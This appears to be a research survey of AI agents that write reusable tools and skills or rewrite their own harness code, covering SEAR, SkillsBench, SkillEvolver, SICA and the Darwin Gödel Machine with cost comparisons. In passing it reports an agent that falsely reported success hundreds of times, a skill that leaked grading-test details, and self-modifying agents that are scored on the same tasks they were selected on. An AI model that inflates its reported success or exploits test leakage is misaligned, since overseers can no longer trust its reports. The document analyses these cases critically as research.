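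To find out whether reuse explained the rest of Llama 3.1's gain, the researchers ran LEGO-Prover at the same cost but blocked it from sharing lemmas between problems, though it could still develop and improve lemmas within each problem. It solved 30.9% of problems, compared with 29.0% when it could share them. The difference is about five problems and could easily be luck, but there is no sign that sharing helped. The researchers suspect that Llama 3.1 is better at improving code than at writing it from scratch, which would make LEGO-Prover's repeated revisions useful even without a lasting library.

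A fair comparison for TroVE lets the model answer directly 15 times instead of five. These direct answers were more accurate than TroVE's on nine of ten sets of questions with Llama 3.1, and on six of ten with CodeLlama, an older model.

The sets where TroVE stayed ahead don't show a benefit from reuse either. Its largest lead was on precalculus with CodeLlama, where it scored 20.4% against 15.4%, but none of its correct answers there reused a saved function. On the TabMWP table questions, TroVE reused its functions thousands of times, but it scored 40.1% with CodeLlama, while the plain model scored 44.3% with only five attempts.

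AgentOptimizer showed no gain even before any correction for compute. With GPT-4o, it solved 61.7% of precalculus problems for about $11, including the cost of building the library, while the agent without a library solved 63.3% for $1.87. Across seven comparisons, AgentOptimizer tied two and lost five. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had to use newer models and a different random sample of problems than the original study used, which may be why they didn't reproduce its gain.

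DynaSaur is an agent that writes a Python function for each action and can save it for later. It achieved record results on GAIA, but its developers reported that it rarely reused its functions. Their comparison allowed every agent up to 20 steps, regardless of how much each step cost. Voyager's comparison with other agents counted prompting rounds, which also ignores differences in cost.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stress that they haven't shown library learning to be impossible. They suggest training models to do it, or using conventional software to find the parts that several programs share. Their tests used maths and table questions and models from 2025 or earlier. Competition problems may offer especially little chance for reuse, because each one tends to need its own trick. An office that receives the same kinds of invoices every month could gain much more from a library.

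### When a tool pays for itself

Let $C$ be the cost of making a tool, including failed attempts and the admission check, and let $s$ be the amount it saves each time the agent uses it. After $n$ uses, the tool has paid for itself if

$$n > \frac{C}{s}.$$

Suppose a tool that reads invoices costs $2.00 to make and cuts the cost of a task from $0.10 to $0.06. It saves $0.04 per use, so it breaks even after 50 uses. An office that used it once a week would take almost a year to get there, and by then a supplier might have changed its invoices in a way that stops the tool from working.

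The savings from useful tools also have to cover the cost of making the unused ones. If the agent makes ten tools at $2.00 each and uses only two, those two have to save $20.00 in total to break even, which takes 250 uses each.

The catalogue has a cost too, even in tasks that use no tool. If the agent uses the library in a fraction $f$ of its tasks and the catalogue adds a cost $h$ to each one, the condition after $N$ tasks becomes

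$$N(fs - h) > C.$$

A saving of 4 cents on one task in ten averages 0.4 cents per task. If the catalogue adds 0.5 cents to the cost of each task, the library will never pay for itself.

None of the libraries that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues built with AgentOptimizer made problems cheaper to solve. Building the precalculus library with GPT-4o cost $8.73. Running the agent on 80 problems then cost $2.20 with the library and $1.87 without it, so using the library on more problems would have added to the loss.

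The rule assumes the success rate stays the same. A tool that raises the success rate can be worth having even if it saves no money, as long as spending the same amount on extra attempts wouldn't help as much.

### Training a model to reuse skills

SAGE follows the suggestion to train the model. Like DynaSaur, SAGE writes a function, calls it, and saves the function if it runs without an error.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned a high reward. They gave SAGE tasks in pairs from the same scenario, so that a skill from the first could help with the second. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores on the two tasks, from 0 to 1, the rewards are

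$$R_1 = r_1 + \mathbf{1}[r_1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r_2 = 1]\,u, \qquad R_2 = r_2 + \mathbf{1}[r_2 = 1]\,u.$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the second task uses a skill from the first and 0 otherwise, and each $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Completing both tasks earns a reward of 1 for each, or 2 for each if the agent also reuses a skill. The agent completed 60.7% of scenarios when trained with the reuse bonus and 55.4% when trained without it.

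In the headline result, SAGE generated 59% fewer tokens than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no library. Most of that saving probably didn't come from the library. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues had also trained SAGE to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs, which tended to be brief. The table includes a model with the same imitation training but no library.

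| Agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Tokens generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 3,613 |
| The same, after imitating Claude | 66.1% | 51.2% | 1,284 |
| SAGE with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 1,937 |
| SAGE with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 1,475 |

The model that imitated Claude used even fewer tokens than SAGE. The last two rows give the best estimate of the library's effect because they use the same trained model. The library cut token use by 24% and raised the share of completed scenarios by almost six percentage points. Reuse therefore helped, though only between very similar tasks.

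Training seems to have mattered, because giving the same model a skill library before training lowered the share of tasks it completed from 34.7% to 30.7%.

The study reports compute use but doesn't fully control for it. It counts only the tokens the agent generates, not the skills and other text it reads. It also leaves out training, which ran on 32 high-end graphics processors.

### Skills for desktop programs

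Hu, Liang and Zhu kept the model fixed. Their agent repeatedly attempted a fixed set of tasks in each of four programs, including 26 tasks in GIMP over 35 rounds. A second copy of the agent attempted the same tasks with a skill library that stayed empty. Neither copy had any skills for the first five rounds, so skills could not have caused any difference between them in those rounds.

| Program | Score with skills | Score with empty library | Difference | Difference in the first five rounds |
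|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 80.2% | 74.4% | +5.7 | −4.0 |
| VLC (media player) | 64.0% | 45.4% | +18.6 | +4.7 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 63.9% | 52.0% | +11.8 | +9.1 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 74.7% | 62.3% | +12.4 | −6.7 |

The agent with skills did better in all four programs, but in Writer it was already 9.1 points ahead before it had any skills, so the library may have added very little there. Hu and colleagues ran each version only once per program, and the early differences show how much two identical agents can differ by chance.

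They also traced which task each GIMP skill came from. Of the agent's calls to `get_skill`, 43.3% retrieved a skill from a different task, far more reuse than in LEGO-Prover. The other 56.7% retrieved a skill from the same task, which the agent had often attempted many times before. These figures measure how often the agent opened a skill, not whether it followed the instructions or whether they helped.

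Some skills never became useful despite repeated work. One task, making the background of an image transparent, led to three related skills. The harness kept accepting edits to one of them, `gimp-add-alpha-channel`, but the agent completed the task in only 2 of 35 rounds. The problem may have been misplaced clicks, which better instructions couldn't fix because a separate model chose where on the screen to click.

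The study gives no cost figures. The version with skills made extra model calls to propose and write them, so part of its lead could have come from the added computation.

### Skills for robots

SEAR has the strongest evidence that reuse can help fixed models. Each agent has one or two hours to write, test and revise a program that controls a simulated robot arm. One version keeps a library of code and notes from earlier tasks, while another starts every task with an empty library. A separate program then grades the finished robot program from ten starting positions the agent hasn't seen. The table gives the results on RoboLab, the hardest of five groups of tasks, with three runs per model.

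| Model | Without a library | With its own library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (first 58 tasks) | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Across all five groups, a library added 12.0 points on average when the model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without one. It added only 0.9 points when the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, since there was little left to gain, and 3.0 points when it succeeded less than 30% of the time. Weak models saved little worth reusing and rarely used what they saved.

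A skill library helped Kimi K3 write a program to put a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl. Without the library, its program failed from all ten starting positions because the gripper landed on top of the banana. With the library, the program reused a skill from an earlier banana task that found the fruit's long axis and gripped it across the middle, and it succeeded all ten times.

The content of the library mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.6% on RoboLab when Wang and colleagues gave it the library that Claude Opus 5 had written. It did worse with its own library, which mostly contained recipes for locating particular objects. The model could evidently use good skills but hadn't written enough of them.

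Finished programs still imported only 16–21% of the skill files in a library, and the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40–68% of all uses. But a few popular skills can be useful enough to justify making the rest. For example, 66 later programs used one skill for gripping the rim of a bowl.

Reuse can also spread mistakes. In one experiment, the agents practised without a grader and had to judge their own success. In one run, Claude Opus 5 used only sixteen attempts as the basis for a program that checked whether an object was in the right place. It then reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. The agent had saved the program's result as a fact, so every later session relied on it. The run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

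SEAR controls for cost better than the SAGE and GIMP studies, but only partly. The agents had the same amount of time for each new task with and without a library, and the gains were larger than the differences between repeated runs. But the agents could use different amounts of computation in that time, and Wang and colleagues didn't count the earlier sessions that produced the library as part of its cost. Leaving those sessions out is reasonable if the agent had to do the earlier tasks anyway, because the library then adds only the cost of saving and maintaining the skills. If the earlier tasks were just practice, their full cost belongs in $C$.

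Extra attempts are also a strong alternative to a library. Running three full sessions on each RoboLab task without a library and keeping the program with the best validation score added about 15 points, more than the library added for any model except Kimi K3. However, this takes three times the computation on every new task and requires a reliable way to pick the best program.

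## Skills written by agents compared with skills written by experts

Skills written by experts help agents considerably. Skills that an agent writes in one pass, without trying them out, help little or not at all and often lower the agent's score. Agents write much better skills if they can practise on similar tasks, see how a test script scores each attempt and revise the skill. On average, these skills have worked nearly as well as the experts' or better, but the agents practised on near-copies of the test tasks and could read the practice answers.

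### How much expert skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without expert skills on 87 tasks from professional work, such as estimating flood risk from river data and scheduling a factory's machines. A test script checks the finished files for each task and always gives the same result for the same files, so no model acts as judge. In the latest version of the study, 18 pairs of model and harness each attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

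Expert skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 pairs improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Some of the largest gains came from a single piece of specialist knowledge. In the flood task, the skill specified the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

Longer skills didn't help more. The five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7 points on average, though five tasks are too few to be conclusive. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by 7.4 points at most. In logs from such tasks, Li and colleagues found skills that steered the agent towards an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or towards software it couldn't debug.

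An ordinary user would probably gain less from skills than the benchmark's average of 16.6 points. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, so the benchmark over-represents tasks on which skills help. Its skills also average 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general circulation. The study has no control with equally long but irrelevant text, so some of the gain could come just from giving the model more text.

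### Skills written in one pass

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write these skills for themselves. The test used two separate sessions for each task:

1. In the creator session, an agent receives the task's instructions and files, but not the expert skills. Its only skill is Anthropic's skill-creator, which explains how to write skills. The prompt asks for one or more skill folders, or "packs", that would help with this type of task, and forbids the agent to solve the task itself.
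2. In the solver session, a fresh agent attempts the task with those packs installed in place of the expert skills. It sees none of the creator's reasoning.

Three of the 18 pairs took part. All three did worse with their own skills than with none:

| Harness and model | No skills | Own skills | Change | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | −8.1 | 61.2% |
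| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | −11.3 | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | −11.5 | 60.8% |

Each pair is missing between three and eight of its 261 runs with its own skills, and the scoring appears to count these as failures. Even if they had all passed, the losses would still be about 7, 10 and 8 points. Claude Code ran at a higher effort setting with its own skills than without them, so too little effort doesn't explain its loss.

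The first version of the study, from February 2026, reported a mean loss of 1.3 points across five pairs with older models. In that version, the same agent wrote down what it knew about the task and then solved it, without a handover to a fresh agent. In the later *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna wrote its own skills before solving each task, and its pass rate fell from 45.5% to 42.9%. One-pass skills did not help in any of the three tests. The much larger losses in the latest version of the first study are probably partly due to its two-session design, although the models also differ.

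### Inside the failed runs

Li and colleagues audited twelve solver runs to find out what had gone wrong. Most of the runs came from tasks with an extreme gap between the agent's own skills and the alternatives.

The most common problem was that the solver never opened the packs. This happened in ten of twelve audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, whose logs contain no sign that the agent listed, read or mentioned a skill. (The paper gives twelve both as the size of the whole audit and as the number of runs from these two harnesses, although it also describes Claude Code runs, so the exact share is unclear.)

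Unopened packs can explain the lack of a gain, but not an 11-point drop. Either the agents used the packs more often in the runs outside the audit, or something else differed between the runs with and without packs. The audit doesn't show which, so much of the loss for Codex and Gemini CLI remains unexplained.

Claude Code had a different problem, because its creator and solver worked one after the other in the same sandbox and shared a single trial. In a task to convert a 3D scene to another file format, the creator produced a correct file and checked it, but saved it only in a temporary folder because the prompt forbade it to solve the task. The log ends while the creator is still writing the skill, before the solver had produced an answer. Claude Code normally passes this task, both with expert skills and without any skills.

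In another task, the agent had to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The pack stated as a "critical gotcha" that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the solver used the script without questioning it. Every other step was right, but the answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert skill for this task warns against assuming that the coordinates are in millimetres.

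Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed this task's test script to also accept the millimetre reading. So the pack's assumption was defensible, and the zero score was partly due to the original script. The example still shows how an agent can trust a confidently worded instruction without checking it.

The clearest success for self-written skills came from leaked test information. The task was to fix a web page whose parts jumped around as it loaded. Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the expert-written one. But the agent that wrote this skill had worked inside the sandbox used for grading. The skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the tests would check, so it would be little use on another page.

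The audit concentrated on extreme cases, so its proportions don't apply to the whole experiment. The creator sessions for Codex and Gemini CLI are not public, and Gemini CLI's logs omit the results of tool calls. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the overall loss combines the effects of poor content, solvers that didn't find the packs, and creators that interfered with the solvers.

*SkillsBench* also did not test skills that an agent refines over many tasks. Each agent wrote its packs for one task, without seeing how a solver did with them or having a chance to correct them. The experts' skills had been tested more, because reviewers ran several agents with and without each skill and could send a submission back for changes. Models may have helped write some of the "expert" skills, since the contributors' checklist requires people to write the task instructions themselves but has no such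 rule for skills.

### Skills revised after practice

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, let the agent try its skills out. They used 83 of the SkillsBench tasks and a practice version of each, with different data and file names but the same structure and style of test. The agent that writes the skill, here called the optimiser, works in two rounds:

1. Four fresh agents attempt the practice task, each with a different strategy, and the test script scores them. The optimiser compares the passes with the failures and writes a skill.
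2. Four more agents attempt the practice task with that skill installed. The optimiser looks for places where the skill misled them or where they ignored it, and patches it.

After each round, a separate session checks the skill for details copied from the practice task, such as file names. A fresh agent then attempts the real task five times with the finished skill.

The second round can fix the most common problem in the SkillsBench audit. One skill for planning household actions had correct instructions, but no agent opened it because its description didn't seem relevant. The optimiser rewrote only the description, all five test runs then opened the skill, and the pass rate went from 0 to 100%. (The new description named the benchmark task, however, which would not help an agent with a similar job elsewhere.)

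Skill∞, the system built by Tao and colleagues, gives the optimiser more freedom. The optimiser can write up to four candidate versions of a skill, choose which failures to work on and stop when it finds little left to improve. An independent reviewer can reject a candidate. The procedure is itself written as a skill, called a meta-skill, which the optimiser first improved by practising on several skill-writing tasks.

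Both groups tested their skills on the same 83 tasks, but with different models:

| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Luna in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Written in one pass | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| Written by experts | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver, one round | 48.2% | not tested |
| SkillEvolver, two rounds | 56.9% | 54.5% |
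| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | not tested | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | not tested | 60.7% |

SkillEvolver's skills scored 13 points higher than the experts' in the first column and 2 points lower in the second, so its advantage depends heavily on the model, the harness or both.

Skill∞ scored 4.3 points higher than the expert skills, a difference of about 18 of 415 runs. Most of that lead came from five maths tasks, where it scored 92% and the expert skills 40%. On the other 78 tasks it led by just over one point. Expert skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance. Skill∞ also led by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 with another harness, so chance alone probably doesn't explain its advantage on this set of tasks. But with the original meta-skill it only matched the expert skills, so the lead depends on one improved version of the procedure.

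### What the optimisers saw

Both optimisers received much more information than the creators in SkillsBench. They saw full logs of the practice attempts and the test script's result for each. They could also read the practice task's tests and reference solution. SkillEvolver's instructions permit this only when the logs leave a question unanswered, while Skill∞'s original meta-skill includes instructions to read the tests routinely and the solution as needed.

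Tests and solutions for a practice task can reveal the rules by which the real task will be graded. In one of Skill∞'s tasks, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and without a useful skill it failed every test run. On the practice version, the optimiser detected that single parts came out right but combined ones didn't. It found the correct grouping rule in the reference solution and put it into a script. With the finished skill, the agent passed all five test runs.

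The script contains a general rule rather than the answer for one scene, so it should work on other scenes with the same requirements. But the optimiser learned the rule from a worked solution to a near-copy of the test. In the invoice case, this is like giving the agent last month's folders with the correct totals and a program that computes them, then testing it on this month's folders.

The real tasks were therefore held out, but other tasks of the same type were not. Zhang and colleagues blocked the optimiser's access to the real task's files and tests, which rules out direct copying. For Skill∞, Tao and colleagues also used a task about 3D scenes to improve the meta-skill, and they don't say that they excluded it from the 83 test tasks. If it was included, its result could change the overall score by at most 1.2 points.

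When the practice version differed more from the real task, the skill could make the agent perform worse. In one form-filling task, the practice version used a medical form and the real version used a small claims court form. The optimiser learned to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. That suited the medical form, but the court form has boxes that should be ticked "no" by default. The agent passed all four runs without a skill and failed all five with one. A second round of practice on the medical form only reinforced the rule.

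More practice also hurt the agent's performance on an invoice fraud task, where its pass rate fell from 60% after one round to 40% after two. In the second round, the agent kept working on a rule about missing order numbers, a problem it had already solved in the first, and neglected a fault in name matching that treated "Vendor 1" and "Vendor 11" as the same company.

### What a practised skill costs

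Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a SkillEvolver skill at $3.92, or about $325 for all 83 tasks. They attribute only 28 cents of the $3.92 to the second round, which seems low because each of its four practice runs used nearly as many tokens as those in the first round.

Writing one skill with Skill∞ took about 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens. The provider had already cached most of the input tokens, which made them cheaper. SkillEvolver used a similar number of tokens with the same model. Improving the meta-skill took another 98 million input tokens, about as many as writing eleven skills, but Tao and colleagues had to do this only once.

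A finished SkillEvolver skill cut token use by about 82,000 per run, or 19%, though that figure compares runs on the real tasks with runs on the practice versions. In a rough estimate that combines the two studies, a skill that took 8 million tokens to write would have to be used about 100 times to save that many. The main reason to write one is therefore the higher success rate. Neither study compared its skills with the plain agent at equal compute.

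### Skills made from one successful run

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called MUSE, which runs on GPT-5.5 and first attempts each task without skills. If a run succeeds, MUSE turns the record of that run into a skill. It then attempts the same task five more times with the skill installed.

This produced skills for 47 of 75 SkillsBench tasks. The table separates those tasks from the other 28, whose figures are calculated from the published averages.

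| MUSE's skills | 47 tasks with a self-written skill | Other 28 tasks | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Its own | 85.2% | 0% (no skill to test) | 53.4% |
| Written by experts | 81.2% | about 24% | 59.7% |

Over all 75 tasks, the experts' skills scored six percentage points higher than MUSE's own. MUSE's skills did better on 47 of the tasks, by four points, or about ten runs in 235, but it could already do those tasks three times out of four. It never solved the other 28 alone, and those are the tasks where an expert's knowledge can add the most.

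MUSE wrote each skill from a successful run on the same task that was later used to test it, so the test tasks were not held out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. They inspected all 50 skill packages and found no expected answers in them, but some relied on file names, folders or ranges of numbers from the original run. Their framework can use unit tests to decide whether to accept a skill, but only 8% of the packages contained any.

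The experiment shows that a saved skill can make an occasional success reliable. MUSE completed a spreadsheet task in one of five runs without a skill and in all five with a skill. The skill named the right software library, listed the formula patterns and added a step that recalculated the results from the source data. But on a heating-control task, the success rate fell from 80% to 20% because the skill repeated a calibration procedure that had happened to work once.

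MUSE's skills also helped another agent. Hermes, which used the same model in a different harness, scored 59.0% on the 47 tasks without skills, 64.3% with the experts' skills and 82.8% with MUSE's. So MUSE's skills contained useful information about these tasks. But Codex and Claude Code, which made skills by the same method and with the same model, did slightly worse with their own skills than with the experts' on the tasks their own skills covered.

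Results on a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, give less reason to think that self-written skills can replace expert ones. The benchmark has 100 tasks, with several for each of 20 types. MUSE scored 43% without skills, 48% with skills it wrote itself and 72% with skills written by experts.

Making a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens, far fewer than SkillEvolver or Skill∞ needed. Using the skill saved about 80,000 tokens per run compared with no skill, so the total savings would exceed the tokens spent making it on the fifth use. This estimate leaves out the attempts on the 28 tasks that never produced a skill.

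### Iteration, feedback and task selection

Task selection explains MUSE's lead over expert-written skills, because the lead disappears when the other 28 tasks are included. Task selection doesn't explain the results of SkillEvolver and Skill∞, which include tasks the agent couldn't solve alone.

The most useful comparison for those two systems is with Anthropic's skill-creator, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to run without a person. The adapted version also revised its skill twice, and one of its components could read the practice task's tests and solution. But a model graded its trial runs, whereas SkillEvolver received the test script's results. The adapted version cost more, at $6.97 a task, and reached only 33.9%, compared with 48.2% for SkillEvolver after a single round.

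Part of that gap comes from a choice about when to write a skill. Zhang and colleagues didn't run SkillEvolver on 20 tasks that the agent could already do, and used the agent's score without a skill instead. The skill-creator version did write skills for such tasks, and success on them fell from 94% to 45%. The gap is still large on the remaining 63 tasks, where the paper's breakdown gives averages of about 28% for skill-creator, 31% for the experts, 46% for one round of SkillEvolver and 54% for two. The breakdown somewhat favors SkillEvolver, since it implies an overall score of 62% instead of 56.9%. An office could get some of the benefit by not installing a skill for work that its agent already does well.

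Test results are the most likely reason for the rest of the gap, though the two systems also differ in other ways, including SkillEvolver's use of four separate strategies. Evidence from other settings supports this. *FreeEvolve* (2026) describes skills that guide one agent in improving another. In every environment, a version learned from the results of earlier runs beat one that a model had rewritten without seeing any results. Chen's experiment also showed that rewriting without feedback can make expert-written skills worse.

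Iteration helps when each round adds new test results. SkillEvolver's second round added 8.7 points with the same model and tasks, but it also included four more scored attempts, so the gain could come from revising again, the extra information, or both. On a subset of tasks where Skill∞ was already known to work well, its pass rate similarly rose from 47.5% with one candidate to 82.5% with eight, and each candidate came with its own score.

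Feedback therefore explains most of the difference between skills written in one pass and skills refined through practice, but nobody has yet confirmed this by running the same optimiser for the same number of rounds with and without the test results. It is also unknown how well the experts would do if they could revise their skills after reading the same practice logs.

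## Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents edit their own harness as well as adding tools. Two systems from 2025, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised their scores on a programming benchmark by at least 30 points this way, without changing their underlying models. Part of the gain came from fixing weak points in the starting agents, such as a file editor that could only overwrite whole files. Some evidence suggests that such agents also get better at improving themselves, but there is no evidence that their progress speeds up.

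### From adding tools to editing the harness

If the invoice agent's harness reacts only to crashes, the agent will miss wrong totals no matter how many tools it adds. An agent that can edit its harness can add a step that checks the totals.

The harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit it as it would any other program. A bad edit can do more damage than a bad tool, however, because it can leave the agent unable to edit anything. Most of these systems therefore keep an archive of earlier versions and run a loop like this:

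1. **Choose.** The program picks a version of the agent from the archive.
2. **Change.** That version receives records of past attempts and makes one change to a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The program runs the new version on a benchmark.
4. **Keep or discard.** The new version enters the archive with its score, or the program discards it.
5. **Repeat.** The program goes back to the first step.

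People usually write the code for choosing and testing, and the agent can't change it.

Benchmark scores guide this search, so researchers need to confirm the final score on held-out tasks and in repeated runs. Even if the score is confirmed, a better coding agent isn't necessarily better at improving agents. To test that, researchers can have an early version and a late version each modify the same starting agent, then compare the results.

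### STOP

Programs that modify themselves are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to remove the bad ones.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, were the first to use a language model in a program that improves its own code. They started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. If $I$ is the improver, $u$ the scoring function, $s$ the original program and $L$ the language model, the new program is $I(u, s, L)$. The improver's own score is its average result over a set of tasks $D$:

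$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big).$$

An improver with a score is itself a program to improve, so STOP gives it its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

GPT-4 wrote improvers that used established search methods. One common version kept several of the best programs and developed each further.

The main test was a puzzle in which a program has to work out which digits of a string determine its label, when some labels are wrong. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on 50 held-out puzzles rose during the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong.

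STOP tests the improver itself, so it gives direct evidence that the improver got better. Zelikman and colleagues gave one of the more successful improvers five new kinds of task, and it beat the original improver on all five. It scored 75.1% on a set of logic problems, up from the original's 21.2%, but only 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, up from 20.6%. These were small problems that a computer could score quickly, far simpler than repairing a large program.

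### SICA

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to a full coding agent, SICA. Their loop always builds on the version with the highest overall rating, which combines accuracy, cost and speed:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right).$$

Here $p$ is the benchmark score, and $c$ and $t$ are the cost and time per problem. A version that scores 40% at $2 and 120 seconds per problem is rated 0.55. One that scores 50% at $4 and 200 seconds is rated 0.48, so the loop would select the less accurate version. The harness stops any attempt after five minutes and halves its rating.

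The main run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used o3-mini to help with difficult reasoning. The most important test was a fixed random subset of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix reported bugs in real open-source software.

| Test | Start | After round 15 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 17% | 51% | 53% (round 14) |
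| Editing files | 82% | 91% | 96% (round 6) |
| Finding where a program defines a name | 35% | 40% | 43% (round 11) |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 65% | 71% | 71% (round 15) |

(Neither 17% nor 53% is a whole number of problems out of 50, so some problems may have been left out or earned partial credit.)

The reported rise from 17% to 53% is too large to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain. The score was 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Picking the highest of sixteen scores this noisy tends to overstate the gain.

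Two kinds of tool that SICA made for itself stood out. It began with an editor that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote editors that changed just the relevant lines. In round 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of Python code. Its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in that round, but the scores were erratic, so the tool may not account for the whole increase.

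Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting agent's scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. An agent that used to run out of time could therefore gain many points without getting better at working out what was wrong with the code.

SICA gained little where the model already did well. The rise on LiveCodeBench was about three problems out of 50. In a separate run on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the starting agent averaged 76% across the two. Later versions improved only slightly. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of its added reasoning steps interfered with the model's own reasoning.

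The reported scores come from the same problems that guided the search, so they aren't held-out results. They also come from a single run of each experiment. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones and that a poor start often led to more poor suggestions, so another run could turn out quite differently. The scores measure only how well each version handled the benchmark, so they don't show whether later versions were better at editing themselves.

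### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for a language-model agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark test and kept a growing archive of agents, loosely imitating evolution.

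Unlike SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't always build on the best version. It gives each version $i$ a weight that rises with its score $\alpha_i$ and falls with its number of working offspring $n_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

The chance of choosing a version is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible versions. A version that scores 50% and has four offspring has a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none has a weight of 0.27, so the program is almost three times as likely to choose it. A new version stays in the archive even if it is worse than its parent, as long as it can still edit code. This proved useful because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

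Before each change, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a failed task and suggests one general improvement to the agent. The agent then makes the change to its own code.

The starting agent had only a command line and an editor that overwrote whole files. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The best agents could edit part of a file, make several attempts at a problem and use a model to choose among them.

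Extra attempts cost money, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the original, so the gains were not measured at equal compute. The search on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000. At their price of $350 for a test of 60 tasks, the same money would pay for roughly 3,800 attempts at individual tasks.

#### Tests without parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with different parts changed or removed:

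| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always building on the latest agent brought almost no progress, because one harmful change held back every later agent. Building on the best agent, as SICA does, worked much better but still fell well short of the full system.

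In the third row, the original agent made every change. This search reached 39% instead of 50%, and only 32.5% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Agents that had improved at coding therefore seem to have made better changes to themselves. But this search cost about $10,000 and the full search cost more than twice as much, so some of the difference may be due to extra computation.

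Only the full system on Polyglot was run more than once. Its three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is fairly stable. The SWE-bench run, which was more expensive, was not repeated.

#### Results on new tasks and models

The best held-out evidence also comes from Polyglot. On the full benchmark, about three-quarters of which the search hadn't used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Excluding the 50 search tasks, the final score works out to roughly 29%, about double the starting score but well below the 38% on the search tasks.

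The SWE-bench score is less protected against overfitting because the search used the same tasks to choose agents, and o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that the agents had memorised answers.

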